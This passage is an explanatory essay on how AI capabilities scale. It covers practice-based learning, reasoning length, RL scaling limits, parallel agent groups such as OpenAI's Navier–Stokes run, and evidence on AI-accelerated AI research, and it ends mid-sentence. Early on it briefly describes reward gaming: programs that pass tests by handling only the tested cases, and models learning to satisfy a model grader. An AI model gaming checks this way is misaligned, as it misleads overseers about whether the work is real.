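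DeepSeek tested a close variant of this in January 2025 with R1-Zero. During reinforcement learning, it gave a base model problems and automatic checks but no worked solutions. The share of problems the model solved on AIME 2024, a national mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

The language-model counterpart to AlphaZero's self-play is weaker in some respects. If all 16 solutions to a problem are wrong, or all are right, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that problem. AlphaZero didn't have this difficulty because its opponent was always exactly as good as it was. A developer training a language model has to keep finding or generating problems of the right difficulty. Villalobos and colleagues give the example of DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data.

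A right-or-wrong verdict also carries at most one bit of information, even if the solution runs to thousands of tokens, whereas pretraining provides feedback on every token. Learning from practice therefore takes a lot of compute for each thing learned. Verifiers can also miss errors. A program can pass a suite of tests by handling only the tested cases, and a model that learns to write such programs will earn the same reward as one that solves the problem.

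Some AI systems practise in simulated worlds. Genewein and colleagues describe DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learned in a huge number of automatically generated tasks, some of which involved other agents. The rules were simple, and most of the difficulty came from the other agents' increasingly complicated behaviour. With a good enough simulator, developers can collect more experience just by running it on more or faster chips.

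### How much language a child needs

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller et al., 2025) reports that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. The gap is wider for the newest models, such as V4-Pro, whose 33 trillion training tokens amount to about 26 trillion words, or 260,000 times 100 million.

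The BabyLM competitions test how much a model can learn from a child-sized amount of text. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) set limits of 10 million and 100 million words for the two main tracks and supplied text meant to resemble what children encounter. The winning models in the first competition learned by filling in hidden words from the context on both sides. On the competition's tests of grammar and language understanding, they outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many teams imitated childhood by presenting simple text before difficult text, but this mostly didn't help.

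*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the best model was trained both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. Scores also rose strongly with training compute, even though the amount of text was fixed. Like Kim and colleagues' experiments, this suggests that more compute can partly make up for a shortage of text. But the competitions mainly tested language. A hundred million words of conversation and stories may be enough to learn English grammar, but they contain so little chemistry that neither a model nor a child would learn much of it from them.

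One objection to comparing children with models is that natural selection has shaped children's brains over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a language model starts with random parameters. However, evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome. Three billion DNA letters at two bits each come to 750 megabytes, most of which has nothing to do with the brain. V4-Pro's parameters take up more than 4,000 times as much space as the whole genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit a genomic bottleneck in 2019. It leaves little room for inherited facts, but plenty for a good learning method and some useful starting assumptions.

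A different objection, from LeCun, is that children also learn by seeing. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. That is more than a thousand terabytes, about nine times the roughly 130 terabytes of text in V4-Pro's training set. But most of what the eyes send is repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children born blind also learn to talk, usually without much delay, so sight can't be the main reason children need so few words. The second BabyLM competition had a track with images as well as text, and no entry in that track beat the organisers' baseline models. This is weak evidence against LeCun, because captioned pictures are a poor substitute for moving around and handling things.

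Even if both objections are partly right, a brain learns language from an amount of text that would be useless for training a large model with current methods. The shortage of text therefore limits those methods, not learning in general. This favours the weak scaling claim over the strong one, because a model would need a better training method, as well as more computing, to learn as efficiently as a child.

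### Where practice can replace text

In fields with a good simulator or verifier, developers can use computing power to generate training data, so they are no longer limited by the supply of human text. Chess and Go are the extreme cases, but mathematics and much of programming are close to them. Genewein and colleagues expect that a shortage of data could slow progress without stopping it, if developers can generate experience as fast as they add computing power. That condition is most plausible in these fields.

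Elsewhere, developers mostly have to get more out of the text that exists. If the savings from Kim and colleagues' two studies held at full scale and could be multiplied together, they would have the same effect as about nine times as much text. Under the corrected loss formula, that would remove a little over half of the loss from limited data, a substantial improvement that developers could make only once.

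They can also use a model to grade answers that no program can check, as DeepSeek does. This lets models practise writing essays, giving advice and planning strategy, but the model being trained learns to satisfy the grader, and its answers improve only as far as the grader can recognise better ones. Genewein and colleagues think the lack of feedback that works beyond human ability could stall AI self-improvement. Reasoning habits learned in mathematics may carry over to fields without a verifier, which would make the shortage less important there, but AlphaZero's success doesn't show that they must, since its skill at chess was no use for anything else.

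Many questions in medicine, economics and politics have answers that someone can eventually check. Villalobos and colleagues think models will probably have to learn from real experiments and observations at some point to surpass what people know about the world. But AlphaZero needed the results of 44 million games to master chess, and experiments on patients or economies produce results far more slowly than games do.

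## Longer reasoning by a single model

Developers can also improve a model's answers by having it write more before it answers, which requires neither a larger model nor more training text. This works partly because of how transformers compute.

### Why writing steps adds power

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, 61 in DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. Widening the network lets it do more calculations in parallel, but it still runs only 61 layers in sequence before it produces a token. Suppose someone swaps five cups around a table hundreds of times and asks for their final order. The natural method is to follow the swaps one at a time, and a long enough list has more swaps than the network has layers. If the model writes down the order after each swap, that order becomes part of its input, and it only has to work out the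 next swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps as the input gets longer:

| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that suit very shallow circuits, which excludes the cups |
| A few, growing with the logarithm of the input's length | Slightly more at most |
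| In proportion to the input's length | Anything that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in that kind of time |

The claims about what a transformer can't do rest on unproved conjectures, though not on the exponential time hypothesis. The claims about what it can do assume a slightly idealised network with the best possible parameters, which training may not find. Extra steps also don't make hard problems easy. If the best method for a problem takes a trillion steps, the model has to write about a trillion tokens.

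More parameters are a poor substitute for more reasoning steps on such problems. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied networks that calculate the value of a long arithmetic expression. If a network with a fixed number of layers must answer without writing out intermediate steps, its width has to grow faster than any fixed power of the expression's length. But a five-layer network of fixed width can solve an expression of any length if it writes out the steps.

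Multiplication shows a different benefit. To write the answer to 347 × 286 directly, a model has to start with its first digit, which can depend on carries from every column to the right. On paper, the problem splits into small pieces:

347 × 6 = 2,082

347 × 80 = 27,760

347 × 200 = 69,400

2,082 + 27,760 + 69,400 = 99,242

As *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* (2026) points out, each step of long multiplication involves only two digits and a carry. The written work grows with the square of the length, and multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit products, but no step gets harder.

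Unlike the cups task, multiplication can be done by a shallow circuit, so a transformer could in principle do it without writing anything down, but ordinary training doesn't find the method. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports that a network learned a poor method that left out the links between distant digits. When the researchers also trained it to predict the running sum, it learned to multiply without written steps. Writing out the steps can therefore make a method easier to learn even when the network could do without them.

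### How models learn to use the steps

In 2022, researchers found that telling a language model to think step by step improved its answers. The gain was limited because a base model mostly imitates worked solutions from its training text, and people rarely publish their false starts. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made long reasoning popular. DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later with a published training method, as Raschka (2026) recounts in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*.

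DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers. It didn't tell the model to write more, but the model's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. Suppose a model stops to check its work in one solution out of 20, and those solutions are right more often than the rest. Training then makes the model check its work more often on the next batch of problems, without anyone having to write an example of good checking.

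OpenAI's GPT-5.6, from July 2026, has three sizes, each with five or six settings for reasoning effort. In *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, Ng, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2026) made very long reasoning more efficient by keeping only the instructions and the last few thousand tokens in the model's memory, because most of the reasoning in between stops mattering as the model goes on. This made existing models three times as fast without hurting their results and allowed reinforcement learning on reasoning longer than 100,000 tokens.

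Better models don't always reason for longer, though. In *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI testing company Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's coding index while using a third as many tokens.

### What more reasoning buys

OpenAI introduced o1 with a chart on which its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose steadily as it used more computing on each problem. The horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplied the computing instead of adding to it. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that many people were excited because they misread such charts. If every tenfold increase in computing adds ten points, for example, then gaining 40 points requires 10,000 times as much computing.

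The gain from each doubling of computing varies considerably. In *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026), a standard model gained 1.79 points on recent AIME problems per doubling, over a range of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. At that rate, another ten points would take about 48 times as much computing. The paper also tests looped models, which get extra sequential steps by running the same layers several times for each token. They gained slightly more per doubling but were less accurate for the same amount of computing.

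McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured much larger budgets. Most of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They gave six leading models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than testers usually allow:

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
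| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software tests are unsurprising, since neither limit even doubled. On HealthBench, though, 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The budgets also covered more than reasoning, since the models could use tools on three of the tests and resubmit answers on all five, and in half of the runs they received a score for each submission. McFadyen and colleagues capped each burst of reasoning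 at 16,000 tokens, so the table shows the value of working longer more than the value of one unbroken chain of thought.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and help little when feedback is weak. It also finds that tasks that take a skilled person ten times as long need roughly five to ten times as many tokens. This complicates the argument that reasoning is becoming too expensive. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that the cost of running a model can rise because it uses more compute on the same task or because it takes on larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them.

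Running Artificial Analysis' general index with GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort cost $3,013, or $1.67 per task, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. Of that, $2,100 went on the 42 million tokens the model wrote, at $50 per million. Such costs fall quickly. About eleven weeks after testing GPT-6 Astra, the company reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched it for about 15 per cent of the cost per task.

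### Adding ability or drawing it out

Training a model to reason might give it new abilities, or it might make the model more reliable at using what it learned in pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts at each problem. The measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when k was large.

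Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of its attempts, and the trained model solves the first in 90 per cent and never solves the second. With one attempt, the average success rate rises from 2 to 45 per cent. With 200 attempts, the base model has a 98 per cent chance of solving each problem at least once, while the trained model can still solve only the first. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning paths were "already present in the base model", and that training had removed some of the base model's paths.

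One reason is that a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are exactly the problems it would have to learn something new from. The paper argues that a curriculum, which controls the order of the problems, can take a model past the limit.

Longer training may also help. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original failed however many attempts it got. The gains were largest where the original model was weak and smallest where it was already strong, which may be why studies that looked mainly at mathematics and code found so little improvement.

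Large values of k can also overstate a base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 63 per cent chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,000 tries. Lucky guesses can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming, where a random guess almost never passes the tests.

A more basic difficulty is that both sides can be right when a solution is long. Imagine a proof with 50 steps and a base model that gets each step right half the time. It would complete the whole proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 98 per cent per step, it succeeds in 36 per cent of attempts. Training may have only drawn out abilities the base model already had, but in practice nobody could have obtained the proof from that model. Under Legg and Hutter's definition,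 this is an increase in intelligence, because an agent that succeeds once in 10¹⁵ attempts earns almost no reward.

Yue and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about the short training runs of early 2025, but much weaker evidence of a limit on what trained models can do. It also suggests that pretraining strongly shapes what reinforcement learning can achieve.

### How reinforcement learning scales

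A ceiling does appear in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and colleagues. They found that as they spent more computing on reinforcement learning, the share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the computing used, M is the amount of computing that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20 per cent and has a ceiling of 60 per cent, an M of 10,000 chip-hours and a B of 1, it reaches 40 per cent after 10,000 chip-hours, 56 per cent after 100,000 and just under 60 per cent after a million.

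The performance ceiling of reinforcement learning depends on the training method and the model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes a study that used more than 400,000 chip-hours. In it, a larger model overtook one with 8 billion parameters using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A developer whose training has levelled off can therefore start again from a better base model.

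The ceiling is also hard to estimate from a curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that scores usually level off long after most researchers have run out of compute. Until then, a formula with no ceiling, in which the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, fits about as well as one with a ceiling. Both formulas gave reliable forecasts for mathematics at up to twice the compute used to fit them, though developers are interested in far larger increases. The forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable.

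Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the returns from reinforcement learning are poor even without a ceiling. From OpenAI's published charts, he estimates that a developer needs 10,000 times as much of this training to match the gain from 100 times as much computing per answer. At that rate, ten times the training helps only about as much as three times the reasoning. Companies could afford the early gains because they had been spending so little on this kind of training. Ord expects further increases to become impractical soon, which would leave longer reasoning, with its extra computing for every question, as the main way to keep improving models.

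Epoch AI replies that Ord's data on reinforcement learning are limited. They come from one company's early reasoning models and mostly from one mathematics competition. Ord expects better reasoning models to need more tokens, so Astra's shorter solutions also count against his view. They don't refute it, because OpenAI changed Astra's pretraining as well as its reinforcement learning.

### The Illusion of Thinking

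In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which became the best-known criticism of reasoning models. They tested such models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work.

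On easy puzzles, models that answered directly did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed almost completely on hard ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. Shojaee and colleagues doubted that the models could reason generally.

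In a reply he wrote partly as a joke, Alex Lawsen soon pointed out a serious flaw. Another puzzle asks the player to get pairs of people across a river in a small boat. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, it has no solution, yet the Apple team marked the models wrong for not finding one. Lawsen also objected that the models had to list every move. At about ten tokens a move, the 32,767 moves for 15 disks take some 330,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. When he instead asked for a program to print the moves, models wrote it correctly.

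The token limit doesn't explain all the failures, because the models were already failing at around ten disks, where the 1,023 moves required would have fitted easily. A small, constant error rate could explain more of them. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right will solve seven disks 88 per cent of the time, ten disks 36 per cent of the time and twelve disks less than 2 per cent of the time. Its performance would seem to collapse as disks were added, even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same.

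*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) found roughly this pattern in small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The models' chance of success fell exponentially as problems got longer. Larger models could handle longer problems, with diminishing returns, but didn't need fewer tokens.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the broad conclusion that reasoning models can't cope with hard or unfamiliar problems no longer holds for later ones. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and it also learned the rules of ARC's unfamiliar games. The narrower finding, that errors accumulate over a long series of steps, follows from arithmetic and applies to any model that makes mistakes and doesn't correct them. A model that can run programs avoids much of this problem,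 as a person with a computer would.

### When longer reasoning doesn't help

Longer reasoning can make a model more likely to go wrong. In 2025, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues asked models questions such as how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, and added an irrelevant probability about the fruits' varieties. The answer is two, but Claude models of the time tried to use the probability and answered incorrectly more often when they reasoned for longer.

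On some tasks, extra reasoning still doesn't improve the results of late-2026 models. *LOLPlay* (2026) set models 36 tasks in the video game League of Legends. Astra completed nine at low effort, nine at medium and six at high. Its response time more than doubled between low and high effort, and the game continues while the model reasons. The problem is therefore more the delay than the quality of the reasoning, and faster chips would reduce it. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which asks models to organise scattered information, higher effort lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's average score by 1.0 point, which is too little to distinguish from chance. But this was a weak test, because the model used only 12 per cent more tokens at higher effort.

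An average gain can also hide losses on individual tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) describes a case in which a model solved 16 more tasks overall at higher effort but failed some that it had solved at lower effort. Some of those failures may be luck, since a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. But the paper found that agents at higher effort went about tasks differently, as well as thinking for longer.

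### Whether today's models soon stop gaining

Genewein and colleagues write that today's models have "fairly limited headroom for test-time scaling", meaning that extra computation per question soon stops helping. They conclude that this extra computation wouldn't turn an AGI into a superintelligence. They cite mathematical results from October 2026, so they mean the claim to cover recent models.

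AISI found that until late 2025, many models in its cybersecurity tests levelled off quickly because they lost track of what they had done and couldn't recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, the best models have productively used token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. In another AISI study, models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Their progress rose with the logarithm of the tokens they used, and going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved it by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off.

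Tillman's proposed explanation, in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), is that o1 and R1 benefited from extra tokens only up to about the length of reasoning they had practised in training, whereas some newer models keep improving well beyond it. He adds that this may be true only in some fields, particularly those where a model can recognise partial progress. Outsiders can't easily check his account because companies don't publish how long their models reason during training.

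The results from autumn 2026 are mixed. GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 more than tripled with more reasoning effort, which is hard to explain if headroom is limited. The tests with League of Legends and scattered information showed no such gain. Genewein and colleagues' claim is therefore out of date for cybersecurity and for at least some mathematics and unfamiliar games, but still plausible where a model gets little useful feedback.

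Even where the gains continue, they become expensive. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens, a billion tokens cost $40,000 and a trillion cost $40 million. If prices keep falling five- to tenfold a year, a fixed budget will buy at most about one more tenfold increase in tokens each year. On a logarithmic curve, that would produce steady rather than accelerating progress. Newer models may do better than this. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sees some reason to think that each generation improves most at high levels of spending, where newer models reach some scores that would have been almost impossible for earlier ones at any price.

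## Many copies of a model working in parallel

Developers can also run many copies of a model at once. The copies can attempt the same problem separately, which gives more chances of a rare success, or they can divide the work and share what they find.

### Repeated attempts

If a model solves a problem in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

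1 − (1 − p)^k

If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is the chance that one fails, raised to the power k. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts therefore has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, and is almost certain to succeed in 10,000. A model that succeeds once in a billion attempts has only a 0.001 per cent chance of succeeding in 10,000. Extra copies can make a rare success reliable, but they help very little when the model almost never succeeds.

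The formula also overstates what a group of identical copies can achieve, because their attempts aren't fully independent. If a model wrongly rates an approach as hopeless, most of its copies will avoid it. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that copies of Claude Fable 5 have highly correlated biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

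One right answer among a thousand is useless to someone who can't tell which it is. Taking the most common answer works if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, but it would discard a right answer that appeared only once in a thousand attempts. Finding that answer takes a very accurate verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones. A thousand attempts would produce, on average, one right answer and ten wrong ones that pass, so an accepted answer picked at random would usually be wrong. The rarer the right answers, the fewer errors the verifier can make. The proof checker Lean makes almost none, provided that people have stated the theorem correctly, so this method suits mathematics unusually well, whereas no comparable check exists for a business plan or a peace treaty.

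### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026, OpenAI used a large group of agents to settle one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem asks whether a smoothly moving fluid that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

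On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They launched agents on all the open ones, using an unreleased model much stronger than GPT-6 Astra. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Groups received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, so some tried to prove that a fluid's flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down.

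The researchers also set some easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved one of them, a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. It used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of around 10,000 agents that had received ideas from other groups found the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

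The Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, so the agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens, 130 billion would cost $6.5 million. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison applies the same price to the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted, and gets $15 million. The real cost may differ, since OpenAI hasn't set a price for the model it used.

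The rumour concerned two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had spent about a year working on related problems with the help of AI models, following an approach that Scientific American attributes to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI acknowledges that they proved this first. Its own agents solved the version without a force, and the company says that neither the agents nor its researchers saw the pair's work before publication.

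Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster said in a statement quoted by Willison that he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI later wrote that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. It also offered Buckmaster a chance to write a paper on its result, but refused to include Alpöge because he worked for a competitor.

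The dispute also makes the run harder to interpret as a test of what agents can do alone. Even if the model learned nothing from the drafts, OpenAI had heard from the rumour that such problems might now be within reach. People also chose the problems, moved the agents and decided when to share ideas between groups. The agents still found and wrote the proof, which mathematicians had been seeking for about 90 years. It's unclear how much the number of agents contributed, because the model was new too and OpenAI's account doesn't include a smaller group's attempt at the same problem.

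### Whether a large enough group would be superintelligent

Genewein and colleagues accept that running more copies doesn't make any one of them more intelligent. But they argue that millions of fast human-level copies could be superintelligent together, just as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could. Unlike employees, the copies can start with the same knowledge and exchange information far faster than people can talk. An AI chief executive might be able to communicate directly with every worker, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management.

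Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence involves tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. If there are 30,000 experts, that is 300,000 years of work. A million copies, each working at ten times human speed, would do as much in about 11 days.

But a year of work by a typical person can't replace a year of work by an expert. A million people who know no advanced mathematics would be unlikely to prove a hard theorem, however well they cooperated. This objection is weaker for AI, because a system that reached human level at its worst tasks would be far above human level in mathematics and programming.

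Groups of people also get much of their strength from differences between their members. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question whether copies of one model, given different instructions, can gain as much from working together. They also warn that a false belief could spread through a group as its members persuade one another. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) objects more generally that groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent. A verifier such as Lean protects against some of these failures, because it rejects a faulty proof even if 10,000 agents believe it.

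### The part that has to be done in order

Even perfect cooperation can't speed up a task without limit. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the gain from extra processors depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. If that share is s and there are n workers, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

| Workers | Speed-up if 10% is sequential | Speed-up if 1% is sequential |
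|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 100 |

If a tenth of the work has to be done in sequence, 10,000 workers finish about ten times as fast as one, and adding another 990,000 makes almost no difference.

It is hard to say how much time OpenAI saved by using 10,000 agents, because under Amdahl's law the saving depends on how much of the work was sequential. If all the agents ran for 88 hours, they worked for a total of 100 years. One agent would have needed that long only if none of the work was sequential and the agents never duplicated work. If a tenth of the work was sequential, one agent could have finished in about 880 hours, or 37 days.

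In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that adding agents mostly makes work faster. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows, and may stop altogether. Forecasts of explosive self-improvement assume far larger gains. Naam admits that there are few experiments so far and that better ways to divide up problems could increase the gains.

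The distinction between speed and intelligence is less sharp than Naam's argument requires. In practice, one agent can't find a proof that would take it a century, so a group that finds it in four days has an ability the single agent lacks. Bostrom allows for superintelligence of this kind, as do Genewein and colleagues. Naam's evidence matters more if the hardest problems depend on an idea that no copy is likely to have, because extra copies then help about as little as they do when the odds are one in a billion.

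Extra speed can also require far more tokens. If 10,000 agents finish a task ten times as fast as one agent, but all keep writing until the end, they use 1,000 times as many tokens. This tradeoff depends on how well the task divides and how the agents are organised. Genewein and colleagues cite Toby Ord among the researchers now studying it.

Amdahl's law applies to a single task of fixed size, though. A company with a million agents can work on thousands of problems at once instead of finishing one problem faster, and OpenAI has already produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch. The law also limits only the gain from adding copies, not the gain from making each copy faster. If each copy thinks 100 times as fast as a person, the sequential thinking also takes a hundredth of the time, but waiting for a crystal to grow or a patient to recover takes as long as before.

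### AI research done by AI

These limits matter especially for AI research. If scaling can't produce superintelligence without new ideas, many copies of a model working as researchers might find those ideas. Better AI could then do still better research, a process called recursive self-improvement. So someone who accepts only the weak scaling claim could expect much the same outcome as someone who accepts the strong one, as long as scaling produces systems good enough to do the research.

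According to Trammell, standard economic models of this process assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. He thinks this is implausible when the number grows very large. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. In AI research, each step of a training run depends on the one before, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make any single run much shorter. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work.

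Trammell therefore adds to the model the ability to use many researchers at once, and treats it as a technology that can improve. If this ability improves as quickly as the supply of AI researchers grows, progress can accelerate as much as the standard models predict. If it improves somewhat more slowly, progress still accelerates, but later. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary growth, automation could make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which of these cases is true. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find where extra agents start to duplicate work.

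### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data on Anthropic's models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

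*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI's help with research. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

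Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The main measure was an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year on a scale whose units are open to dispute.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, so if those don't grow any faster, better algorithms have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the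 work increases, it has to increase by the square of the speed-up:

2² = 4 to 3² = 9 times as much work

New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times. Cotra compares a tenfold boost to researchers living through ten days for every day outside, which is worth far more than having ten times as many colleagues. She writes that a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

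Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. METR allowed for growth in the computing power used to train models, but companies also use computing power to test ideas, and a company whose researchers had become faster would have good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

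(research work)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

Doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much research work if computing stays the same, but only twice as much if computing doubles too. On this account, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The argument relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do. But if it is right, Cotra's extrapolation is too fast, because a company can't keep increasing its experimental computing as easily as it can run more software.

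Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, to roughly double the earlier pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In an amended stock-market filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

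### Whether the process can sustain itself

Faster research doesn't have to lead to an explosion. In September, Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the feedback from better AI to better research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A simplified calculation shows why that matters. Suppose that each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement r times as large. The total is then

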